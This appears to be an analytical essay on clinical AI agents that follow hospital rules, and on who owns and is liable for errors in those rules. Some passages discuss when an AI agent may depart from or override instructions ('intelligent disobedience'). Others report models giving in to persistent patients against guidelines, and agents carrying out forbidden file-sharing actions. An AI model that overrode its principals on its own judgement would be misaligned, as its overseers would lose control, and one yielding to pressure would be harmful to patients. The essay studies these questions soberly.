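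Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports results for 23,132 high-risk patients. The death rate fell from 23.1% before the system to 18.6% after it, and the share of stays with a call to the team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

This was not a randomised trial, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the fall. The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw percentages, but by 18% after adjustment for risk, so the later patients were probably less ill to begin with. They may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. The hospitals also trained staff and added other alerts, and the researchers credit the whole package.

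The definition of "high-risk" could cause a subtler problem if it depended on reaching the alert score. Suppose 23 of 100 high-risk patients die. Under the new system, staff measure patients more often, so 20 milder cases also reach the score at some point, and one of them dies. Mortality in the group falls from 23% to 20% although nobody's treatment has improved.

Other before-and-after studies looked more closely at what happens when a call to the rapid response team no longer depends on a nurse. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, studied a hospital in Riyadh where ward nurses had recorded vital signs by hand, calculated the score and called the team themselves. After a wireless network began sending the readings and scores straight to the team, resuscitations fell from 3.8 to 2.3 per 1,000 inpatient days. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in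 *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a similar change in two ward areas of a British hospital. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 8.1% of patients (173 of 2,139) to 6.5% (147 of 2,263).

*Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* suggests why this might help. When the system relied on doctors and nurses to call, it missed unstable patients who met the criteria. Staff presumably used good judgement in not calling for some of these patients, but other calls were overlooked or delayed. None of these studies can separate the effect of automatic calls from other changes over the same period. Their results agree, but they all concern rules that bring help, so they don't support rules that keep help away, such as "send no page below 5".

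### Changing the rule for one patient

Doctors can also make an exception in advance by altering a patient's calling criteria. For example, a man with chronic lung disease may normally have an oxygen saturation of 90%, which scores 3 points on the standard NEWS2 scale and would trigger a review by the medical team at every reading. His doctor can write a lower limit on his chart. NEWS2's second oxygen scale sets standard lower limits for some of these patients.

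An altered limit avoids several problems with on-the-spot exceptions. A doctor who knows the patient sets it calmly and in writing, and it applies to every reading, whoever is on duty. An agent can follow it as faithfully as the original rule, and an inspector can see who approved it.

The new limit may stay in force after the reason for it has gone, or it may silence an alarm that has a different cause. If the man develops pneumonia and his saturation falls from 93% to 90%, nobody will be called.

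Doctors mostly alter limits for patients who are already very ill, so comparing deaths among patients with and without altered limits would mislead a hospital, just as comparing compliant and noncompliant sepsis care would. The hospital would learn more by finding the readings that would have triggered a call under the standard limits but didn't, and counting how many of those patients got worse in the next day. An agent could log these readings automatically.

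### Agents that users can talk round

An agent that may make exceptions needs to tell a good reason from a persistent request. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 models in the role of an emergency doctor. Each model received the relevant guideline and an instruction to be helpful and empathetic while following it. A second model played a patient who wanted something the guideline advised against and kept asking for ten rounds, whatever the doctor replied.

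| Request | Share of conversations in which the model gave in |
|---|---|
| CT scan for a low-risk headache | 44.0% |
| Antibiotics for viral sinusitis | 37.9% |
| Opioids for new back pain | 27.2% |

The patients tried five tactics, including fear of a brain tumour, stories about more generous doctors and claims about published research. Each worked about equally often, between 35.1% and 39.3% of the time. Success varied far more by model than by tactic. Seven models gave in less than 10% of the time, including two that never did, and six gave in more than half the time. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Two physicians who reviewed 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the automated scoring.

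The simulated patient was unusually stubborn, since few real patients would repeat a request ten times. More importantly, no patient had a good reason for an exception, so a model that refused everyone would get a perfect score, even though it would also refuse a scan to someone whose headache began with sudden weakness in one arm. The study shows that many models can't be trusted with discretion when the person they're talking to wants a particular answer, but it didn't test whether the two models with perfect scores could recognise a valid exception.

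Exceptions also make an agent harder to audit. If an agent always follows the rule, an inspector can check a million decisions with a short program. But someone has to judge whether the reason for each exception was good, and an agent that departs from the rule in 5% of those decisions would produce 50,000 exceptions to review.

Following a rule consistently also helps its owner find out whether it works. Patients who score 59 and 60 on a deterioration index are nearly alike, but a strict threshold of 60 triggers an alert only for those who score 60, so any sudden difference in outcomes probably comes from the alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* uses this method, called regression discontinuity, on four units of one hospital. If an agent sometimes alerted staff at 59 and sometimes stayed silent at 60, depending on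 how ill the patients looked, the comparison would no longer be fair.

### The argument for intelligent disobedience

Guide dogs learn to refuse a handler's order to move forward when a car is approaching. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems working with people should have a similar ability, because a system that obeys harmful orders is a poor teammate.

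Mirsky describes a five-step model. The agent has standing objectives, such as keeping the handler safe. It works out what the handler wants now, then how the handler intends to get it. It then checks whether that plan conflicts with its objectives. If it does, the agent mediates by proposing another plan, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the order. So most of this "disobedience" is much milder than the name suggests. For example, a guide robot might take the next turn as ordered but suggest a different route because the current one leads to a crossing the handler can't use safely.

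In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model the handler and the dog as a mathematical game. A leader proposes an action, and a follower either obeys or blocks it. The leader knows which actions reach the goal but not which of the others are harmful, while the follower knows both. If a safe path to the goal exists, the players reach the goal when both use their best strategies. The follower blocks the harmful proposals and obeys the rest.

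The game can also get stuck in what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", where no available action reaches the goal and the follower can keep blocking harmful proposals forever. Nobody gets hurt, but the leader never arrives. A hospital agent that withheld every doubtful treatment could leave a patient stuck too, but a patient with sepsis gets worse while waiting.

The good result depends on the follower always recognising harm, which real systems do not, as Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge. Their reward scheme shows what changes if the follower is unsure. In the version intended for training software, the follower gains 1 for blocking a harmful action and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. It also loses 1 for obeying a harmful order and gets 0 for obeying a harmless one. If *p* is the probability that the order is harmful, and we consider only the current step, blocking is better when

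*p* − (1 − *p*) > −*p*, which means *p* > 1/3

A badly calibrated follower that estimates the risk at 40% when it is really 4% will block many orders it should obey. The scheme also gives a needless refusal the same weight as an injury, which would be wrong in most hospitals.

When a guide dog refuses to cross, the pair stand safely on the pavement and the handler can give another order. Adam Hart's refusal to start the fluids in Nevada similarly gave a physician time to step in. Many agents lack this advantage. The ward agent's rule, for example, told it to do nothing, so departing from the rule would have meant acting.

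### When an obedient robot does better

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, analyse the choice between obeying and acting on one's own estimate. A person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot always obeys. Another treats her past orders as evidence of what she wants, then takes whichever action its estimate rates best. The researchers measure the second robot's advantage as

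advantage = E[reward from the robot's choice − reward from obeying the order]

where E is the average over situations. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and does better unless she always gives the best order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it also learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

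A robot that sometimes departs from orders can do worse than one that always obeys if its model leaves out something the person giving the orders cares about. Suppose a manager tells an agent to book scans on the older of two machines. The agent considers only waiting time and cost, and the newer machine is better on both, so the order looks like a mistake. But the manager knows that the newer machine has been producing blurred images. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten relevant features, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some of these features could do worse than an obedient one. It also disobeyed more often than it should have. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant features did not have this problem, and still did better than the obedient one.

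They also suggest a way to detect the problem. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their experiment) and checks whether each order could be the best choice according to its model. If the model is complete, nearly every order will pass this check. If many fail, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. By the same reasoning, an agent that finds many of a hospital's rules pointless should suspect that it has misunderstood the hospital.

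The person in Milli and colleagues' model gives each order for the situation at hand, but a manager writes an operational rule months before the patient arrives and can't know what will be in the patient's notes. The manager and the agent may therefore each lack information the other has. The manager may know that the response team is short of staff, and the agent may know that a patient's legs are mottled. The case for obedience is strong when the agent disagrees with the rule about facts that its author had considered, but much weaker when the agent has a fact about this patient that the author could not have had.

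### When a departure is justified

Meehl's broken leg has the features that make a departure safe, and the arithmetic above explains why they matter.

The fact that prompts a departure from the rule has to be clear, because an agent that acts on vague impressions will make many bad departures for each good one. It should be rare, because an agent that keeps making the same exception has in effect written a new rule that nobody approved. If the fact comes up every day, the owner should decide once how to handle it. It has to make departing better than following the rule by a wide margin, so that a modest error in the agent's estimate would not reverse the conclusion. The rule must not already account for it, since otherwise the agent is overruling a decision the owner has made. Finally, waiting must cause harm, and if someone with authority can answer in time, the agent should ask.

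| Condition | Man with mottled legs | Woman with a dialysis catheter | Anxious patient who wants a CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Yes, in a nurse's recent note | Yes, visible on her chest | No new fact |
| Rare | Not very | Not very | No |
| Strongly relevant | Yes | Yes, to the fluids | No |
| Absent from the rule | Yes | Apparently | No, the guideline covers such patients |
| Delay costly | Yes | Yes, but a physician was nearby | No |

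An extra page would have been justified for the man that night, since it would have caused one false alarm if the agent was wrong. The hospital should then have changed the instruction, because mottled skin is not very rare. In the woman's case, the right departure from the rule was to hold the fluids for the minute it took to get a physician's decision. An agent had no reason to choose a drug as well.

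An agent has few past cases from which to learn what a rare fact implies, but sometimes the reason the fact matters is clear without them. A broken leg obviously keeps people from going to the cinema, and a nurse can explain why a large volume of fluid is dangerous for someone whose kidneys don't work. If an agent can point only to a pattern it has seen a few times, the rule is probably the better guide.

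## Who should own an error in the rule

An extra page would have protected the man with mottled legs for one night, but somebody has to change the instruction to protect the next patient. Somebody may also owe the man compensation, and his family will want to know who was at fault. Fixing the instruction, paying compensation and taking the blame often fall to different parties. If the manager who wrote the instruction has left, his successor has to fix it but isn't to blame for it. The hospital's insurer may pay for the man's care even if it didn't know about the agent. If nobody could have foreseen the problem, nobody is to blame, but somebody still has to change the instruction.

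The owner of a rule is the person or body with the authority and duty to change it. Ownership determines only who must fix an error in the rule, but it also influences blame and legal liability, because both tend to fall on whoever could have prevented the harm.

### Six candidates

We can test each candidate for ownership of the error on knowledge, control and power. A candidate has knowledge if they knew of the flaw or could have found it with reasonable effort, control if they can decide whether the agent works under the rule, and power if they can change the rule's wording. The table applies these tests to the ward agent.

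| Candidate | Knowledge of the flaw | Control over the agent | Power to change the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Physicians, which wrote the score | Knows the score's limits, but has never seen the instruction | None | None, though it can revise NEWS2 |
| Hospital, which wrote the instruction and set the threshold | Can test it on its own records | Full | Full |
| Vendor, which sells the agent and connects it to the records | May have seen the same fault at other hospitals | Can restrict or withdraw the product | Only if it supplied or locked the wording |
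| Developer of the language model | Knows how the model treats instructions in general | Can withdraw the model | None |
| Supervising clinician | Sees some of the patients | Can act for one patient at a time | Can usually only ask |
| Agent | Could open the nursing notes | None | None |

Only the hospital passes all three tests. The Royal College of Physicians would own an error in NEWS2 itself, such as too few points for a fast pulse. But the College's published protocol includes a nurse's assessment for patients with low totals, and the hospital left that step out.

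The hospital needs to name a post whose holder can rewrite the instruction, obtain the records needed to check it and switch the agent off. Naming the hospital itself as the owner is too vague, because each of its thousands of employees can assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. A ward manager who wrote the instruction isn't the owner if only the medical director can approve a change.

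The agent had the best information that night, but it has no money to pay damages and no licence to lose. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that AI can't take over the duty to own outcomes, however accurate it becomes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would license AI as a health care provider. Even this bill would not make the software itself answerable, because the licence holder is a company. If the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa.

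### When somebody knew

The versions of the invented case in this table differ in who knew of the flaw. The answers are judgements about fairness, and a court might decide differently.

| What happened | Who must fix it | Who should pay | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the hospital noticed the gap, although NICE's advice on mottled skin was in print | Hospital | Hospital | Whoever approved the instruction without checking it against the guidance |
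| Nurses had reported the gap to the manager twice | Hospital | Hospital | Mainly the manager |
| The vendor had seen the same instruction miss patients elsewhere and kept quiet | Hospital, once the vendor has told it | Mainly the vendor | Mainly the vendor |
| The vendor had locked the threshold so that the hospital couldn't change it | Vendor, while the hospital stops using the agent | Both | Vendor, and the hospital if it knew |
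| The danger sign was unknown to medicine until this case | Hospital | Nobody, unless the country compensates patients without fault | Nobody |

The duty to fix the instruction stays with whoever has the power to change it. Payment and blame depend much more on who knew about the flaw. A vendor that knew and said nothing is responsible for much of the harm, but that doesn't make it the right body to decide how many pages a particular ward can handle.

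Suppose instead that the agent had recognised the signs of sepsis and recorded this in its log, but no person knew. The hospital had the information in its own systems but had given the agent no way to pass it on. The law often treats what employees learn at work as known to their employer, but it isn't clear that a court would treat an agent's log the same way. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) quotes a specialist who thinks there is not yet enough case law to tell how courts will handle harm from agents.

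### Carrying out somebody else's specification

Courts have long dealt with people who followed a faulty specification exactly. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), a contractor had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard. The Navy's plans required him to reroute a sewer that crossed the site, and he built the new section as specified. About a year later, heavy rain and a high tide burst that section and flooded the site. The plans had omitted a dam in a connecting sewer, and that dam had sent extra water into the new section. The Supreme Court held that a contractor who has to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them, even if general clauses in the contract require him to inspect the site and check the plans.

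Later courts have limited this protection to detailed designs. A contractor who promises a result and chooses how to achieve it normally bears the risk, and a contractor who notices an obvious defect must raise it before building. "Page at 5" resembles a detailed design, so a vendor whose agent carried it out would have a good argument for protection. That argument would be much weaker if the vendor had promised an agent that "detects deteriorating patients".

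*Spearin* was a dispute between the two parties to a contract, whereas a patient is an outsider. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) is closer in this respect. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash off the coast of Virginia. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment escapes liability for a design defect if three conditions hold:

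1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The duty to warn exists because a supplier would otherwise have an incentive to keep quiet about a danger. It might lose the contract by reporting the danger but would lose nothing by staying silent.

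The government contractor defence exists to protect the federal government's freedom to make trade-offs in military design, so a vendor selling to a private hospital couldn't use it. The defence can leave a victim with nobody to sue, because American service members generally can't sue the government for injuries related to their service. If the law excused a hospital's vendor for following the rule and the hospital for buying a certified product, an injured patient could also have nobody to sue.

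Nurses have a duty to question orders that are plainly dangerous. In *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (1962), a doctor in Louisiana ordered 3 cc of a heart drug for a three-month-old baby. He meant the syrup but did not write that down. The nurse knew only the injectable form. She consulted colleagues, including two other doctors, but did not call the doctor who had written the order. She injected the drug and the baby died. The appeals court held both the nurse and the prescribing doctor negligent. New York's highest court stated the general principle in *Toth v. Community Hospital at Glen Cove* (1968) that a hospital is normally protected from liability when its staff follow a doctor's orders, unless the orders depart so clearly from normal practice that a prudent person would ask about them.

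In all these cases, someone who carries out another's specification can rely on it until they know of a danger or, for nurses, plainly ought to know of one, and then they have to speak up. By that standard, the agent or its vendor had no duty to question the threshold of 5 for every patient, but should have spoken up once the notes recorded mottled legs and no urine since the previous evening.

### Where the comparison with software fails

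A builder or a nurse who keeps quiet about a flawed instruction can lose money or a licence. An AI agent faces neither penalty, so a duty to warn works only if it falls on a company that must build the warning into the product.

The specification is also harder to separate from the work when a language model does the work. When a sewer bursts, engineers can compare the pipe with the drawings. But a language model has to interpret its instructions, and a vague one such as "page for unstable patients" may work well until the developer updates the model. The hospital could then blame the model and the developer could blame the wording, and both might be partly right. The ward's threshold avoids this problem because it can be read only one way.

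The test in *Boyle* depends on what the supplier knew, so it is hard to apply to a vendor whose agents work in 200 hospitals. The agents might log the same doubt about the same rule thousands of times without anyone at the company reading it. If the law counts only what the staff know, the vendor is better off not looking, which restores the incentive the Court tried to remove. It would be better to count what the vendor could have found by searching its logs, although patients' privacy limits how much it may read.

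### Product law in Europe and safety standards in England

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers compensation for harm caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). A recital in the directive treats AI system developers as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

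Article 11 contains two defences that matter for flawed rules. Under one, a manufacturer isn't liable if the defect comes from complying with legal requirements. A hospital's own instruction is not a legal requirement, and a professional guideline becomes one only if the law makes it binding. A European equivalent of SEP-1, the American sepsis measure, would probably not qualify, because SEP-1 grades hospitals and does not order treatment.

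The other defence protects the maker of a component when the defect comes from the finished product's design or its manufacturer's instructions. A model developer could use it against a claim over an agent that a vendor designed badly. The vendor couldn't use it to blame the hospital, because the vendor makes the finished product and the hospital is its customer. If the hospital assembled the agent itself, it might count as a manufacturer, since the definition includes those who develop a product for their own use. A public hospital could still argue that it was not acting commercially.

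A vendor might also argue that its product was safe and the hospital configured it badly. Because the directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account, a patient could reply that customers will predictably choose a bare threshold, and that a safe product would warn them about it. If both the product and the hospital's mistake contributed to the harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the vendor, which can then try to recover a share from the hospital. A contract can't limit what the vendor owes the patient.

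The publisher of a score is much less likely to be liable, because the directive doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result under the previous law. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The reader could still try to sue for negligence under national law.

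England uses two safety standards to prevent harm from health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the health organisations that deploy the software. Each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a log of hazards and a written argument that the risks are acceptable. The manufacturer gives its safety report to the deployer, which then assesses the system in its own setting. For the ward agent, the manufacturer's log would include the risk that the agent adds up the points wrongly or receives the readings late. The hospital's log should include the risk of using a threshold that ignores the nursing notes.

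This division closely matches who has knowledge and control, and it requires a named clinician on each side to look for hazards before anyone is hurt. Its weakness is that a manufacturer may list "staff will use clinical judgement" as a safeguard when the hospital has bought the agent so that staff don't have to look, and each side's log can then seem complete even though nobody is watching the patient.

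### American proposals

In the United States, the question is mostly still open. In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, published a liability framework that gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that physicians shouldn't be expected to prevent AI from harming patients when so much is outside their control. The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's losses when a patient sues, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

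In November the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA's policy would make hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible if they require the use of a product that then causes harm. The AMA's members would benefit, so its proposals warrant some scepticism. The federation of state medical boards, by contrast, issued guidance that emphasised physicians' responsibility so heavily that the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen told Law360 he was surprised. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy and implement AI poorly.

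Bettelheim and Owens also mention a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That argument would be weaker for the ward agent, because no doctor made any decision about the man that night.

Utah has produced the most specific text. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that a state office published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. It sorts clinical AI into three classes:

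| Class | What the system does | Where it may operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts or suggests, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | Generally |
| Directive | Carries out a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

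An agent that faithfully executes a hospital's protocol would probably belong to the directive class if paging a team counts as a clinical action. Whoever controls a system that acts before review could face a malpractice claim, as a health care provider could. Under the draft, controllers include the developer and anyone else with the right or the ability to deploy, configure, direct, restrict or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. The hospital that entered the threshold seems to be a controller, and Nonalgorithmic notes that the draft does not rule this out.

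The draft would also require hospitals to record, for every AI tool, which version is running, who may act on its output, whom to tell when it fails and who answers for it. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer, so responsibility for errors the clinician could not reasonably have caught would fall on the bodies that chose and configured the system.

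Utah already has a case in which an approved protocol replaces judgement. In January 2026 it let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often depends on whether the patient's condition has changed, a blood test is overdue or a new medicine interacts with the old one. These could be omitted predictors, though the letter doesn't show that Doctronic's system ignores them. Under the draft, no agreement with the state could waive malpractice liability, so the company and the state would have to consider these factors before a patient was harmed.

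Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports several principles from Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the Food and Drug Administration who would regulate agents as products. He describes an agent as "a technology product sold for profit" that can affect more people in a day than any clinician can. He says regulators should check the maker's claims independently. They should also consider the conditions of use, because the same software may be safe when a patient's own physician recommends it and riskier when anyone can get it. The ward agent, for example, would have been much safer on a ward where nurses still reviewed every patient with a low total, and only the hospital could know whether they did.

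Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that in September the state's governor vetoed a bill that addressed protection for clinicians who override software and responsibility when they don't override it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test case because it involved no AI, so nobody could blame an unpredictable model. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used software to look for welfare overpayments. The law based each payment on what a person earned in that fortnight, but the tax office's records often showed only earnings over a longer period. When someone didn't supply payslips, the system divided those earnings evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as what the person had actually earned in each one.

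Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports no earnings. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the benefit be A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100.

| | Each of fortnights 1–13 | Each of fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
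| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$50 |

The averaged figure implies that she received A$450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so the system calculates a debt of A$5,850 when she owes nothing. The omitted predictor is when she earned the money. Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for those with irregular work, who are more likely to need benefits. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

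The software did what its designers intended. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and held people and departments responsible. In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised that the scheme's method of averaging income did not accord with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out this advice and indicated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister responsible, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask the obvious question about the change in advice. Morrison rejects the finding.

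Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in 2017 that an averaged figure did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. It corrected the decision for one person but left the rule unchanged, and the scheme kept making the same mistake about other people for more than two years.

In this case, the department had to fix the rule, taxpayers paid for the refunds and compensation, and the Commission blamed particular ministers and officials. The case is hard to classify as a specification error because officials who had read the legal advice knew about the mismatches and went ahead anyway. Their fault was a bad aim rather than an oversight. Cabinet could have stopped the scheme but didn't have the legal advice. Owners will sometimes avoid asking about problems if not knowing protects them from responsibility, so ownership has to include a duty to find out.

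Robodebt also shows a limit of the duty to warn. Lawyers, a tribunal member and many of the people affected gave warnings, but nobody had both the power to change the rule and a personal obligation to answer those warnings.

### One owner or several?

The argument for making the deployer the primary owner of the error is mainly practical. The hospital can change its instruction the same day, and it knows how many nurses are on the ward and how many pages the team can answer. Legal economists, following Guido Calabresi, often recommend placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. The hospital is nearly always that party when it chose the threshold itself.

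Splitting the cost can also weaken each party's reason to fix the rule. Suppose a flawed rule will lead to £300,000 in compensation, and a £150,000 review would prevent it. A hospital that expects to pay the whole amount saves money by doing the review. If it expects to pay a third, or £100,000, the review costs more than it saves the hospital. The vendor and the developer, each facing another third, are in the same position, so all three may leave the flaw in place.

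One argument for sharing ownership of an error is that the vendor can see a pattern across many hospitals that each hospital sees only once or twice. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises law professor Nicholson Price's argument that local oversight takes expertise and staff that many smaller hospitals lack. American hospitals may also soon know less about the predictive tools they buy. From 28 December 2026, a federal rule will stop requiring certified record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's article on Utah.

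A small hospital can reduce its risk with little effort by adopting a published protocol unchanged. The ward's manager got into trouble by simplifying one. But this doesn't help when the vendor hides a fault, because the hospital won't know to test for it.

The incentive problem arises only if the parties split the damages in fixed shares. If each pays for its own failures instead, a hospital that skipped its review pays for the harm the review would have prevented, and a vendor that hid a known fault pays for the harm a warning would have prevented. The AMA's "distinct responsibilities" could work like this. Patients shouldn't have to find out which one failed, so Utah's approach of letting them recover everything from one company and leaving the companies to argue over their shares afterwards is sensible.

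One party should therefore own the wording of the rule, and the others should have separate duties. The deployer should own any rule that it wrote or could have changed. The vendor should own defaults that customers can't alter, and should have to look for faults and report them. The model developer should answer for a model that doesn't follow instructions as described, which is a fault in execution. This gives the hospital a lot of responsibility, but a hospital that can't check an agent's rules can decide not to use the agent.

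### The reviewer who takes the blame

A common way to name an owner is to have a clinician approve the agent's actions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called people in such positions a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

If an agent handles 4,000 sets of observations a day and a reviewer spends one minute on each, the work takes 67 hours, or more than eight full shifts. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have about seven seconds for each set. More time might not be enough to catch the errors. The Regulatory Review, summarising Price, reports that clinicians often fail to recognise flawed or biased models even when they have tools that explain the output.

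Jurors may still hold the clinician responsible. Nonalgorithmic's article on Utah describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a bleed in the brain. 56.3% sided with the patient when the story involved no AI, and 72.9% did when an AI had flagged the bleed. That share fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The experiment concerned a doctor who disagreed with a correct flag, so it doesn't measure how jurors would treat one who approved a bad rule. But it suggests that adding software can increase the blame on the human, and that knowing about the software's errors can substantially reduce it.

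Utah's draft answers part of the objection by listing arrangements that don't count as meaningful review. These include checking only a sample of outputs, checking an output after it has reached the patient, letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it, and giving the reviewer too many cases or too little time or information. A hospital that gave a clinician seven seconds per patient therefore couldn't claim that she had meaningfully reviewed the outputs. The reviewer must also have the authority to change or reject the output.

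The list protects people who review individual cases, but they don't own the rule. They can reject an output but can't change the rule that produced it, so they have to reject the same mistake each time it recurs. The owner needs the power to change the threshold, time to study the results, and the right to see what happened to patients for whom the agent did nothing. If the hospital names an owner who lacks these, Elish's objection is right, and responsibility should stay with whoever withheld them.

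Case review on the ward would also have missed the man with a total of 4. The agent sent no page about him, so a clinician who checked every page it sent would never have seen his name.

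## How an agent should detect and flag a likely misfit

The warning about the man with mottled legs therefore had to come from the agent. A flag is a message from the agent that the rule may not fit. For the flag to be useful, the agent has to notice the misfit, judge whether it is worth someone's time, and reach a person who can still change the outcome.

### Checking the case against the rule's purpose

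"Page at 5" doesn't state what the page is for. If the hospital recorded the rule's purpose, the patients it covers and the misfits its owner has accepted, the agent could compare each case with that record before acting:

1. Check that the patient belongs to the group the rule covers. NEWS2, for example, is not for children under 16.
2. Check that the inputs are complete and recent.
3. Search the patient's record for facts that bear on the purpose but are not among the inputs.
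4. Ask whether the rule's author, knowing those facts, would still want the prescribed action.
5. Check whether the owner has already considered such facts and accepted the result.

For the man with a total of 4, the first two steps raise no concern. In the third, the agent finds the nurse's note about his legs and urine. The score is meant to bring help early to patients who are getting worse, so sending nobody works against that purpose, and the hospital has no record of accepting this.

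The agent should ask itself the question in step 4 every time. In the programming study described earlier, several models acted on a wrong diagnosis of a bug but rejected the same diagnosis when researchers asked about it directly. A hospital can measure how well its agent answers the question by testing it on old records of patients whose outcomes are known.

Step 3 works only if the agent can see the missing fact. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) tested what happens when it can't. In one case, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files has a harmless name but contains pay guidance that only human resources staff and managers may see, and nothing the agent can see reveals this. Across 60 such cases, five leading models carried out the forbidden action 90% to 98% of the time.

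Wu and Gong then built a checker with access to a database of who may see what. Before each action, it simulates the result and decides whether to allow the action, block it or ask for clarification. It judged 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that looked only at the visible content. The rules in this test were sound and the agent was missing facts, while the problem on the ward was a rule that didn't take the facts into account. In both cases, the remedy is to get the facts to whoever checks the action. The result is a best case, because the researchers wrote the database themselves and included everything the checker needed, and hospital records are rarely so complete.

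### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

An agent can also look for patients unlike those on whom a rule or model has worked before. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this:

1. Take a set of past patients whose outcomes are known.
2. Give each one a strangeness score that measures how much they differ from the rest.
3. Calculate the same score for the new patient.
4. Work out what share of the whole group, including the new patient, is at least as strange.
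5. If the share is below a chosen limit, such as 5%, treat the patient as unfamiliar.

If *k* of *n* past patients are at least as strange as the new one, the share is (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1). For example, if 3 of 199 past patients are at least as strange, the share is 4 ÷ 200, or 2%, and the new patient counts as unfamiliar. As long as new patients come from the same population as the old ones, the method will wrongly label at most 5% of them as unfamiliar, however the hospital measures strangeness.

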